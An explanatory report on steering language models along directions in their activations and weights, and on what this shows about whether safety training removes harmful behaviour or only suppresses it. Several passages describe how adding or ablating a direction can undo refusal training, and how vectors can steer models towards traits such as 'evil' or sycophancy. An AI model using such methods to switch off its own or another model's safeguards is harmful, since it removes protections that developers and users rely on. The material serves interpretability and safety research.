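# Steering language models along learned directions, and what it shows about where safety properties are held

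## What it means to steer a model, and what is in dispute

Steering changes what a language model writes by altering numbers inside the model, without changing the user's text. A researcher collects examples that have some property and examples that lack it, measures how the model's internal numbers differ between the two groups, and then shifts those numbers along that difference. This can make the model's prose more formal or more cheerful. It can also make the model refuse a harmless request, or comply with a harmful one that it would normally refuse.

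The last of these effects started an argument over what refusal training does to a model. Developers train models extensively to refuse harmful requests. If one push undoes that training, it is natural to suspect that the training never removed the harmful behaviour from the model. Whether that inference is sound depends on what a direction inside a model is and what a successful push shows.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

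A language model predicts the next token in a text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and a typical vocabulary holds between 50,000 and 200,000 of them (Barolo 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Each embedding then passes through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in the largest.

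Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "bank" comes out one way after "river" and another way after "I deposited money at the". The feed-forward part then transforms each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list: each adds its output to what is already there. This running list is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write it as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

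$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $k$. After the last layer the model converts the list for the final token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. To give an idea of the sizes involved, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

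A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text, so they differ from text to text. Its weights are the millions or billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how each layer turns its input into its output. They stay the same from one conversation to the next. Steering can change either the activations or the weights. A change to the activations lasts only as long as someone applies it, while a change to the weights persists.

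### Directions, and the hypothesis that concepts are directions

A list of 4,096 numbers locates a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers locate a point on a map. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their dot product.

In a two-dimensional example, the activation is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the activation lies 2 units along the direction. Adding three times the direction moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the dot product to 5. The activation's component along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), stays at −1. Steering is attractive because, in principle, it can turn up a single property without changing anything at right angles to it.

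Only two directions on a map can be at right angles to each other, but in thousands of dimensions even randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A model could therefore use many more nearly independent directions than it has dimensions. Those directions don't have to line up with the individual numbers in the list. Barez and colleagues note that nothing in the computation of the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes, so researchers look for directions that stand for formality or refusal rather than single numbers.

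The expectation that directions correspond to concepts goes back to word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In its modern version, the idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising it, and count 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

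Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) break the hypothesis into two parts:

- **Strength as length.** The more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation extends along its direction. A slightly formal text has a short formality component and a very formal text a long one.
- **Combination as addition.** When several concepts are present at once, their vectors add up. A formal complaint about a train would be the formality vector plus the complaint vector plus the train vector.

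For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, length may track the degree. For a property that is either present or absent, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests reading length as roughly how much evidence the text gives for it. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, has known counterexamples. The weak version holds only that some are. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, advises against building on either of the hypothesis's two parts, but most work on steering assumes some form of it.

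### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a model on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The model predicts the next token at each position, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model has not been trained to take turns or follow instructions, but it has to model all sorts of speakers in order to predict text by all sorts of people (*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, 2026).

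Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more selective set of material, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train the model first on example conversations that contain good answers, then reward it for the kind of answer people prefer. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well. In the standard set-up, the training signal comes only from the assistant's words, and the user's words serve as context.

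*Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues, in which a base model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. In an experiment that fits this view, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took a direction associated with the assistant character from the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and steered the corresponding base models along it. Given an opening such as "My job is to", the base models tended to continue in the voice of a helpful kind of human. So the direction already had much of its meaning before fine-tuning, and associations such as being an AI came later.

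If training selects one character, the behaviours of the others, including the unpleasant ones, may be either retained or removed. A behaviour is *retained* if it no longer appears by default but the machinery that produces it is still in the network. It is *removed* if that machinery is gone, so the model would have to learn the behaviour again to produce it.

The same terms apply to safeguards. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) examined models that had become less safe after extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Removing components associated with reasoning fully restored safe behaviour, and the paper concludes that the safety mechanisms were still present but masked by the newer abilities. In this report's terms, it claims the safeguard was retained.

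### Four claims about one direction

Suppose a researcher finds a direction for formal tone in some model. She might mean any of four things by this:

1. The property is *readable*: the activations reveal whether a text is formal.
2. The direction is *sufficient*: adding it makes the model write formally.
3. The direction is *necessary*: without it, the model does not write formally.
4. The behaviour *survived training*: after a company has trained the model to be chatty, the machinery for formal prose is still there.

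It is easy to slide from each of these to the next, and each slide needs its own evidence.

Researchers usually read a property from a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property. Formal texts have fewer contractions, for instance, so a probe for formality might be detecting those instead. Even if the probe does detect formality, later layers may never use that information, in which case pushing activations along the probe's direction could leave the tone unchanged. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) similarly notes that in image models, a classifier may separate two categories cleanly even when no consistent direction carries examples from one to the other.

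A failed reading doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent. The model had encoded the board by whose pieces they were, and the researchers had first looked for their colour.

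Suppose the push works, and "can you send me the file" becomes "I should be grateful if you would forward the document". The direction is then sufficient for formal writing in a fairly loose sense. Steering leaves the rest of the network running, so the direction is enough given everything else the model is doing. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, requiring that the behaviour occur when *only* the component in question is active. Whether formal writing normally depends on the direction is a question of necessity, which takes a separate experiment. The researcher removes the direction from every activation and checks whether the behaviour disappears. A request for a letter to a judge might still produce formal prose, perhaps because the model picks up the register of the request by another route.

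If the formality does disappear, and the letter to the judge comes out breezy, that result describes one model at one time. Suppose a company then trains that model on thousands of chatty conversations, and it stops writing formal letters. The weights that turned the direction into formal words may be intact, with something new keeping the activations away from that direction (the behaviour is retained), or the training may have overwritten those weights (the behaviour is removed). Every measurement on the earlier model would be the same in both cases, so those measurements can't show which one happened.

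If pushing the chatty model along the old direction brings back formal prose, the model may have retained its old way of writing formally. A hard enough push may also have produced formal words by a route that the model never used for formal writing. The dispute about safety training is over the same question, applied to compliance with harmful requests instead of formal tone.

### The three positions

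Early steering results encouraged the idea that high-level behaviour lies, at least roughly, along single directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how later work dampened this optimism by showing that the same method could work well for one concept, prompt format or layer and poorly for another. In response, researchers have taken three positions.

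The first view is that safety training leaves the unwanted behaviour in place and adds a control over it. Two sources support this view. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction was both sufficient and necessary for refusal in 13 chat models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists a group of studies in which later training adds a thin wrapper around existing abilities or bypasses them.

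Sceptics reply that steering shows control over a model's output, but not what the model represents. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that the steering pushes that worked in two models were 26 and 77 times as large as the changes the models typically undergo without steering. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that infinitely many vectors have practically the same effect on the output, so successful steering cannot identify which one represents formality or honesty.

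The remaining view is that safety behaviour is held in several places at once, and that any one direction captures only part of it. Barez and colleagues likewise say that a direction can steer refusal without being the only representation of refusal in the network, or a complete one.

These positions can overlap. For example, a model could retain a harmful behaviour while the controls over it are in several layers. But the positions differ on how far to trust a model after safety training. Developers judge such a model largely by its outputs, and Barez and colleagues observe that output tests can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that reliable testing before release has become harder.

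If training suppresses a behaviour without removing it, a model that passes every test may still produce that behaviour once something weakens the suppression, such as a customer's fine-tuning. The concern is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them. If the sceptics are right, successfully steering a model towards a behaviour is poor evidence of a hidden danger, and checking whether training removed the behaviour requires some other measurement. If safety behaviour is held in several places in the model, a developer who protects or monitors a single direction may miss most of the safeguard.

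## Finding and using a direction in the activations

Suppose a researcher wants a chat model to write more politely without asking it to. She needs a vector to add to the model's activations, a layer at which to add it, and a strength. She would usually get the vector by difference in means, averaging the activations on polite examples and subtracting the average on blunt ones. This method involves no training, and *Selective Steering* (2026) calls it the most established way of building a steering vector.

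### From examples to a vector

She begins with about a hundred ordinary requests, such as "Write an email asking a colleague for last month's figures". She makes two versions of each, adding "Be very polite" to one and "Be blunt" to the other. Apart from politeness, the two versions should differ as little as possible, because the average includes any consistent difference between them. If all the polite examples were emails and all the blunt ones were text messages, the vector would be partly about email. Topics that change from pair to pair cancel out because each appears in both versions.

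Difference in means doesn't need much data. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, using 72 pairs of responses per concept. Difference in means kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) used 250 pairs by default.

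The examples also don't have to be realistic. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to improve a small model's mathematics and confirmed that the small model tended to get stuck repeating itself. Astra built a direction for this looping from short made-up passages with and without repetition. The made-up passages worked substantially better than the small model's own answers would have.

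The researcher then runs both versions of each request through the model and records the residual stream at every layer. Each token has its own activation, so she also has to choose a token position. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, reasoning that it influences the whole reply and not only the next word.

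A researcher who finds a direction by comparing two versions of a text must record the activations at a point where the versions already differ. If she gave the model one prompt many times and sorted the replies into polite and blunt, the activations at the end of the prompt would be identical, so subtracting them would give zero. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, demonstrated the problem in a small network that walks across a grid and can take either of two routes. At the square where the routes split, the activation is the same whichever route the network takes. Averaging over later squares produces a vector that describes where the network ended up, not what made it turn. Steering with that vector barely changed the probability of taking the upper route, which was 0.41 with steering and 0.43 without.

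Writing $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for the polite and blunt versions of request $i$, and $h(x)$ for the activation recorded at the chosen layer and token, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^-).$$

The vector $v$ points from the blunt average to the polite average, and its length is the distance between them. Dividing $v$ by its length gives the direction $r = v/\lVert v\rVert$, which has length one.

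### Adding the vector and removing the direction

Additive steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength. Every activation gets the same push, whatever it was before, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards bluntness.

Directional ablation subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r.$$

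Here the change removes more from an activation the further it lies along the direction, and nothing from one at right angles to it.

An example with three numbers per activation shows both operations. The polite average is (3, 1, 2) and the blunt average is (1, 1, 0), so $v$ = (2, 0, 2), with length $\sqrt{8}$ ≈ 2.83, and $r$ ≈ (0.71, 0, 0.71). The new activation is $h$ = (1, 2, 3).

- **Adding half of $v$** gives (1, 2, 3) + (1, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 4).
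- **Ablating $r$** starts from the dot product $r\cdot h$, which is about 2.83. Multiplying $r$ by that gives (2, 0, 2), and subtracting it from $h$ leaves (−1, 2, 1).

The dot product of (−1, 2, 1) with $r$ is zero, so nothing is left along the direction. The middle number stays at 2 in both cases because the direction's middle component is zero. Ablation happened to subtract exactly $v$ in this example. Starting from (0, 2, 1), it would have subtracted only (0.5, 0, 0.5).

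It helps to work out where these points lie along $r$. The blunt average is at 0.71, the polite average at 3.54 and the new activation at 2.83. Adding half of $v$ takes it to 4.24, further than the average polite prompt. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this kind of overshoot by computing the push separately for each activation. They add $c\,r$, where

$$c = \bar z - r\cdot h$$

and $\bar z$ is the average position along $r$ of the examples that have the property. In the example, $c$ is 3.54 − 2.83 = 0.71, so the activation moves to (1.5, 2, 3.5), level with the polite average.

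If the target $\bar z$ is zero, this formula becomes directional ablation. However, zero does not necessarily correspond to "no politeness". In the example, the average component for blunt prompts is 0.71, so ablation sets the component lower than blunt prompts usually do. If a behaviour disappears under ablation, it may depend on the direction, or the unusual value may have caused the change. Setting the component to the blunt average instead would help distinguish these explanations.

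Adding a direction at a single layer can be enough to steer the model, because the residual stream carries the change forward. Ablating a direction at one layer usually isn't enough to test whether a behavior depends on it, because later layers can write the component back. Researchers therefore ablate the direction at every layer and every token.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Difference in means gives a separate vector for every layer, and the simplest way to choose among them is to test each one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) steered two chat models at each layer in turn, with multipliers of −1 and 1, and measured the effect on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions per behaviour. The effect peaked at similar layers for every behaviour they tested, and for the smaller model they report results at layer 13.

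Researchers can choose a layer with less compute by training a probe at each layer and steering where the probe detects the property most accurately, as *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) did for four kinds of values. They still have to check that steering works at that layer, because steering may not change a property that a probe can detect.

A researcher also has to decide which tokens to steer. Stolfo and colleagues recorded their vectors at one token but added them at every token, because models tend to follow instructions less closely as a reply gets longer.

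The most delicate choice is how strongly to steer. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. For every kind, stronger steering produced more questions of that kind, but at high strengths the scores for fluency and format fell. As the strength increased, the polite model would first write "I'd be grateful if you could", then add a thank-you to every sentence, and eventually write only pleasantries and leave out the request.

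Researchers have several rules for stopping in time:

- *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering* sets the push at about 15 per cent of the length of the activation.
- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tries strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical size of an activation, and keeps the highest one at which the model's incoherence score is no more than 10 per cent.
- Yang and colleagues maximise a combined score. A language model grades each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept ($C$), addresses the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$), and the score is the harmonic mean,

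$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

with $O = 0$ if any grade is zero. A polite, relevant but slightly awkward reply with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A very polite reply that ignores the request scores nothing, where an ordinary average would have given it 1.33.

These rules can give quite different strengths for the same vector. When two papers report different results for how well a direction works, it helps to check how each set α.

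### Checking the result

The researcher tests the chosen setting on prompts she did not use to build the vector. Multiple-choice questions are quick to score but artificial. A model that picks the polite option might still write a curt email. Rimsky and colleagues also tested open-ended answers.

She also needs to check quality. For each request, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer would contain, then used the share of yeses as a quality score. Automatic graders are imprecise, though. Yang and colleagues report an earlier test of the kind of grader they used, in which its ratings agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.58), about as well as people's ratings agreed with one another's (0.57). As a control, Yang and colleagues also shuffled the labels on their examples and built a vector from the random split. If this vector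 produces an effect just as well as the original, the effect has nothing to do with the concept.

Researchers can also inspect a steering vector by applying the model's final step, which scores every token, directly to it. The tokens "{" and "json" scored highly for Stolfo and colleagues' vector for writing in JSON, a data format that uses curly brackets. "Islam" and "Pakistan" scored highly for their vector for replying in Urdu. The averaging had captured associations with Urdu as well as the language itself, even though each pair of prompts differed only by the instruction.

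### An application: steering towards a format

Stolfo and colleagues' main experiment tested the basic method on a harmless task. They built vectors for 12 formatting instructions, such as using only lower case or wrapping the answer in quotation marks, and for 19 instructions to answer in a particular language. Each pair consisted of a request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with and without the instruction. They then tested four chat models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters on 163 prompts, using a program to check whether each answer obeyed the instruction.

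The most telling version of the test left the instruction out of the prompt. About 10 per cent of unsteered answers obeyed it by accident, for instance by happening to contain no commas. Steering raised the share that obeyed to about 30 per cent, a statistically significant increase in all four models. The vectors therefore carried usable information about the instruction, but they were a poor substitute for it, since the same models obeyed a written instruction more than half the time without steering. Adding steering to the written instruction produced a significant improvement in only one model, Phi-3.

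If steering did not improve results on the validation prompts at any layer, the researchers did not steer for that instruction, so the 30 per cent includes some instructions for which they had found no working vector. They also took vectors from the chat versions of two Gemma models and added them to the corresponding base models. This worked too, sometimes better than using the base model's own vectors.

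### How the method developed

Researchers first found vectors to add to a language model's activations by optimisation, and only later by averaging over pairs of examples. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to find, for each of many sentences, a vector that would make GPT-2 produce that sentence. They showed that a vector could control a model without changing its weights.

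Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, found directions without the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, took the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it to the activations while the model was writing. The same year, Li and colleagues applied the idea to truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained probes on attention heads, the parallel units within the attention part of a layer, and shifted the activations of only those heads that best separated true answers from false ones.

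*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, combined reading and steering and extended them to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Rimsky and colleagues then replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over many pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, so they differed in little besides the behaviour. Their method, contrastive activation addition, is more or less the recipe described above.

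### Other ways to obtain a vector

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. A researcher can apply it to polite examples alone, without blunt ones, but the largest variation among polite texts could easily be their topic. Zou and colleagues applied it to the differences between paired examples, which removes much of that problem. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researcher also has to find out which end is the polite one.

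**Gradient descent.** Instead of measuring activations, one can treat the vector as a set of adjustable numbers and train it while the model's own weights stay fixed. Given requests $x_i$ and polite replies $y_i$, training looks for

$$v^{*} = \arg\max_{v} \sum_i \log p\,(y_i \mid x_i,\; h \rightarrow h + v),$$

the vector that makes the polite replies most probable when added. This needs example replies, access to the model's gradients and more computing. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) adds that the training is more complex, has more settings to tune and gives vectors that are harder to interpret. It does not always need much data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that a vector trained on one example can change behaviour across many inputs, for behaviours that include refusal and making up information.

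Gradient descent optimises the outcome directly, so it can also find a useful direction where averaging activations cannot. In Poupart and colleagues' grid, a vector built from gradients raised the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82.

**Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary:

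$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant and most of the $a_j$ are zero. Each $d_j$ is a feature, and some features turn out to correspond to recognisable concepts. Training the dictionary is expensive, but someone only has to do it once per model and layer, after which a researcher can look up a politeness feature and add its vector. The difficulty is in picking the feature. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites work showing that results depend strongly on this choice, and a feature that responds to polite text need not be one that makes the model write it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* settled the matter by trial: it steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had changed most and looked more closely at the 40 with the strongest effect.

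**Single neurons.** A layer's feed-forward part consists of thousands of neurons, and each adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. A neuron's output vector can therefore be tried as a steering vector without labelled examples or training. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one may respond to many unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of which inputs activate them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In *Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons based on their descriptions and the passages that activated them most, and found that the output vectors steered about as well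 as trained methods.

### How the methods compare

Two large benchmarks put most of these methods side by side. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders, and that prompting, simply asking for the concept in words, worked better than either. Yang and colleagues' comparison covers more methods and adds eleven measures of side effects, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and false refusals. Here are some of their results for Gemma 2 2B on English prompts, with every quantity on the 0-to-2 scale and each method at its best combined score:

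| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Trained vector, varying strength, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Trained vector, varying strength, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Principal components, sparse autoencoder features and probe directions are missing because each improved the combined score by less than 0.1. The result for sparse autoencoders is especially poor given that the benchmark drew its 500 concepts from the labels of a sparse autoencoder's features.

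Difference in means had little effect, and it reduced fluency nearly as much as it strengthened the concept. The trained vectors were stronger, and Yang and colleagues conclude that learned methods generally offer a better trade-off between effect and side effects. Hewitt agrees that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving quality. However, the last two rows show the same method, and most of its advantage in fluency appears only when it acts at every layer. Some of the apparent benefit of training may therefore come from making many small changes instead of one large one.

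Rankings also depend on how carefully the vector is trained. The plain trained vector in the table has more than twice the effect of difference in means, but the same kind of vector came last in *AXBENCH*. Sparse autoencoders have a similar exception in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, where steering could reach more than 90 per cent of the possible score on four of seven kinds of question and beat written instructions on most of the seven. A well-chosen feature for a narrow task can evidently do much better than the average over 500 concepts suggests.

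However, no activation method in Yang and colleagues' study beat prompting on the balance of effect against side effects. Across a million random weightings of the eleven side effects, prompting remained unbeaten in at least 99.8 per cent of cases on both of the models they tested. Those models had been trained extensively to follow written instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. But the strength of steering can be increased gradually, past the point that a prompt reaches.

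Side effects can also grow when the prompts change. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference in means, the gain in the target concept stayed at 0.31, so measuring that alone would have missed the increase in loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61 and in loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

Vectors for the same behaviour can even have opposite side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B away from inventing facts, once with a principal component and once with averaged differences. The principal component also made the model less likely to contradict the text it was given, while the averaged vector made it more likely to. For that model, the principal component had the best ratio of intended to unintended change. For refusal, difference in means was among the best methods in all three models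 tested. A study that reports the direction for a behaviour has therefore found the direction that one method produces, and another method may give a vector with the same intended effect but different side effects.

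## Finding and using a direction in the weights

A steering vector works only while someone keeps adding it to the model's activations. To release a model that is polite wherever it runs, the researcher has to change its weights. Like an activation, the weights are a list of numbers, though a far longer one, so a change to them also has a direction and a length. Moving the weights along such a direction is called weight steering.

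### Task vectors

The simplest way to find a direction in the weights is to fine-tune the model and see what moved. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the result a task vector. If $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights and $\theta_1$ for the weights after training on polite replies, the task vector is

$$\tau = \theta_1 - \theta_0,$$

and the researcher can build a new model with weights $\theta_0 + \lambda\tau$ for any strength $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives back the fine-tuned model, and $\lambda = -1$ goes equally far the other way. A weight that training moved from 0.30 to 0.34 has an entry of 0.04 in the task vector, and at $\lambda = -1$ it becomes 0.26.

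Ilharco and colleagues tested whether subtracting a task vector would do anything useful. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, after which a classifier rated 57 per cent of its output as toxic, and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The toxic share of the original model's output fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither number, so the effect came from the vector's direction rather than from disturbing the weights. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the obvious alternative, reduced the toxic share only to 1.8 per cent.

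Task vectors can also be added together. Adding the vectors for two image classification tasks gave one model that kept, on average, 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of two specialised models. The best model combining all eight tasks kept 91.2 per cent.

Task vectors can also be combined by analogy, like "king minus man plus woman" in word embeddings. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews, the researchers took the task vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. A mid-sized model reached 93.0 per cent accuracy this way, compared with 92.3 per cent when trained on Amazon labels alone and 93.4 per cent when trained on Yelp labels.

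The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adding task vectors relies on them being nearly at right angles to one another, and that subtracting too much can damage general abilities. Ilharco and colleagues found that most of their vectors were close to perpendicular, but that vectors for similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, were less so.

A task vector also contains everything else that training taught the model. If the polite replies in the training set happen to be long, $\tau$ is partly a direction for length. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, deal with this by using a contrast, as difference in means does. They fine-tune one copy of the model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtract one task vector from the other, which cancels the changes common to both. They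 found that this contrastive weight steering often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than activation steering did, before the model's general abilities began to decline.

### Why the models need a common starting point

Task vectors work only between models that descend from the same trained weights. Suppose two models with the same architecture each have a neuron that responds to greetings. It is neuron 12 in the first model and neuron 900 in the second, because the models started training from different random numbers. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so swapping neurons 12 and 900 in the first model, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would not change the model's output. But a task vector from the first model changes the weights of neuron 12, which might do something unrelated in the second model.

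Fine-tuning usually moves the weights too little to reshuffle the neurons, so a model and its fine-tuned versions keep roughly the same layout. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that adding two task vectors to the shared starting weights produces a model whose internal features are close to the sum of the features in the two separate models. Addition in the weights then looks much like addition in the activations. The shared layout probably also explains why Stolfo and colleagues could use steering vectors from the chat versions of Gemma in the base versions.

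### When a weight edit is a steering vector

In the simplest case the two kinds of steering are identical. Many layers compute $Wx + b$, where $x$ is the input list of numbers, $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a fixed list called the bias. Adding $\alpha v$ to $b$ stores additive steering in the model file, because it adds $\alpha v$ to the layer's output for every token, just as steering at run time would.

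Changing the matrix itself gives a push that depends on the input. The smallest such change is a rank-one edit, in which every column of the change is a multiple of one vector $s$:

$$\Delta W = s\,u^\top, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + (u\cdot x)\,s.$$

The output always moves along $s$, and the dot product $u\cdot x$ sets how far. Suppose $s$ is the politeness vector from earlier, (2, 0, 2), and $u$ detects whether the text is a message to somebody. In an email, $u\cdot x$ might be 2, and the edit adds (4, 0, 4). In a line of code, $u\cdot x$ might be 0, and the edit adds nothing. If $u\cdot x$ is negative, the edit pushes the output towards bluntness.

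Directional ablation fits the same formula. Setting $s = -r$ and $u = W^\top r$ stops a matrix $W$ from writing anything along a direction $r$, because the edit subtracts exactly what the matrix would have written along $r$.

A rank-one edit can also act like a constant vector added to a layer's output. Some of a layer's input channels have nearly the same value for every token. If one of them is always about 5, then adding (0.2, 0) to the column of weights it multiplies adds about (1, 0) to the output every time. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) found that training uses this effect. When Syed fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients in a small Qwen model without bias terms, the changes concentrated on the most nearly constant channel of each of the first three layers. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels.

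Larger weight changes are harder to express as steering. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives when the two agree for small changes and where they differ. A layer adds a computed part $F(x)$ to its input $x$. Changing the output weights of $F$ can rescale $F(x)$ but leaves $x$ unchanged, while rescaling the activation after the layer rescales both.

Suppose a layer outputs $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ equals $x$ for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. The layer turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 unchanged. Doubling $F$ in the weights turns 1 into 3 and still leaves −1 unchanged. Getting 3 by rescaling the layer's original output requires multiplying it by 1.5, which also turns −1 into −1.5.

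In practice, the gap between steering and fine-tuning can be small if the steering is flexible enough. Adila and colleagues trained adjustments that vary with the activation and applied them after each layer. Their accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters. The result may not extend to a single fixed vector, which is much less flexible.

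### Weight edits without fine-tuning

A rank-one weight edit contains a steering vector, so one can build the edit from activations without fine-tuning. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* for three traits: "evil", hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

They first prompt the model to show a trait and to avoid it, discard replies that don't fit, and take the difference in means over the remaining replies. Scaled to length one, this difference becomes $s$. They then need a $u$ that makes the edit push the right way on typical inputs. Any matrix $W$ can be broken down into a set of perpendicular input directions $v_i$, each with a gain $\sigma_i$ that says how strongly the matrix amplifies it. Perin and colleagues add up these input directions, weighted by their gains, and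 flip the sign of any that points away from the average input $\mu$. So

$$u\cdot\mu = \sum_i \sigma_i\,|v_i\cdot\mu| > 0,$$

and the average input always gets a push towards the trait.

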